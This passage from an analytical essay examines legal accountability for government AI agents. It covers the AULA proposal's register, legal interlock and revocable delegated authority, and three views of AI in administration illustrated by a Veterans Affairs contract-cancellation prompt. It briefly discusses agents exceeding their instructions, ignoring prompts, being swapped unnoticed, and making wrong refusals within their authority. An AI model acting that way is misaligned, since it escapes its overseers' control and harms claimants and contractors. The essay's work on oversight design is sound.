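*Law at the Speed of AI*, a proposal from November 2026, would build legal controls around the agent itself. It starts from what it calls the "legal attribution gap". Existing technical standards can establish that an agent exists and has permission to enter a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority to act. The paper quotes Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warning investors that it is unclear when an agent's actions could bind the organisation that uses it.

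The proposed system is called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, or AULA. If a benefits department used it, the process would work roughly as follows:

1. The department enters its agent in an independent public register, which ties the agent to a legal person.
2. It attaches a machine-readable legal document that sets out what the agent may do, such as approve claims of up to $1,000.
3. Before each significant act, a checking component called a legal interlock compares the act with that document and blocks anything outside it.
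4. If the agent passes work to another agent, it can pass on only some or all of its own authority, never more.
5. The system records each result, and the department can revoke the agent's authority at any time.

The document can also refer to legislation. The interlock would use the version in force on the day, and the record would identify that version. Where someone has put a provision into code, a fixed rule applies it. For other provisions, a "semantic evaluator" compares the action with the wording of the law, or the case goes to a responsible person.

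Some of these measures would help with problems specific to language models. The register entry records whether the model is fixed or versioned and includes a check on the system's identity and state, which the interlock repeats before every evaluation. This would make it harder for a supplier to replace a model unnoticed. The limits on the agent's authority are also outside the agent, so they would still hold if it did not follow its prompt.

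However, the semantic evaluator brings back the original difficulty. To judge whether circumstances are "exceptional", it has to interpret the word, and the department needs to know how well and how consistently it does so. A second interpreter may catch some of the first one's mistakes, but it doesn't settle what the law means. An interlock also can't block a refusal that is wrong but within the agent's authority.

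The architecture also suits commerce better than welfare because it relies heavily on contracts. Two companies can agree by contract what their agents may do and who bears a loss, but a benefits department would set the terms without negotiating with claimants. Claimants' protection would still come from legislation and the courts. Attribution is also a smaller problem for public bodies, since a deeming provision already names a responsible official.

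Nobody has yet shown that AULA works. Simulations are under way at a supercomputing centre. The paper lists limits, including that the benefits depend on how many participants register. It also contains an invitation to commercial discussions for governments that might build such infrastructure, which is a reason to wait for independent tests.

### What this does to the three views

The tool view has a good answer to the unpredictability of language models, because choosing an unpredictable tool is still a human choice. Lavingia wrote the prompt, DOGE wanted a quick list and the department decided to use it. *Law at the Speed of AI* gives this answer a legal basis. Negligence law generally requires that the kind of harm was foreseeable, but not exactly how it happened. Once agents are known to exceed their instructions, their unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk, so an official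 who deploys one can't plead surprise.

The reply works for liability, but the tool view still has difficulty explaining the reasons for a decision, since the choice of model doesn't explain why it flagged the maintenance of ceiling lifts. The reply also fails for discretion. When a statute requires someone to consider whether a person's circumstances are exceptional, deciding to use a model is not the same as considering them. Karen Green was entitled to a decision on her own case, and a department would need a law allowing it to hand such cases to a model.

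For supporters of the encoded-policy view, the Veterans Affairs prompt is a nearly perfect example, because one engineer wrote criteria for thousands of contracts in a day without consulting anyone outside the government. The prompt was also far easier to read than Colorado's decision tables, and a hospital manager who read it beforehand could have pointed out that patient care depends on the internet. Lavingia posted a version of the script online with Musk's approval, and contractors wrote to him to ask why they had lost work or how to keep it.

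But a prompt contains less of the policy than code does. Reading the prompt would not have revealed the rule about contracts with no information, which appeared only in the model's answers. To make its policy public, an agency would therefore have to publish the prompt, the model version, and the model's results on sample cases. The people who write the instructions also no longer make all the policy, because some of it comes from how a supplier trained the model.

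Language-model agents strengthen the delegate view the most, since a model that interprets a vague standard does something that only staff could do before. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) argues that agentic systems amount to delegated authority, and that human review at the end comes too late because the important choices lie in the system's objectives. Santoro wants governments to decide in advance what a system may optimise, which data it may use, when it may act alone and what should make it stop. The paper's main example, a city that hands its services to one platform, is invented, and its real examples are mostly risk scores and traffic signals. The Veterans Affairs case supports the argument better, because the reviewers received a list sorted by criteria they had not set.

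It also shows where the comparison with a delegate fails. A new member of staff who found every field blank would probably have asked for the contract. The script gave the model no way to ask for it, though an agent with access to the files could at least have looked for it. But if an agent looked and still recommended cancelling the lifts, the department could only change its instructions or access, or stop using it. The official who gave it the work would still have to answer for the result.
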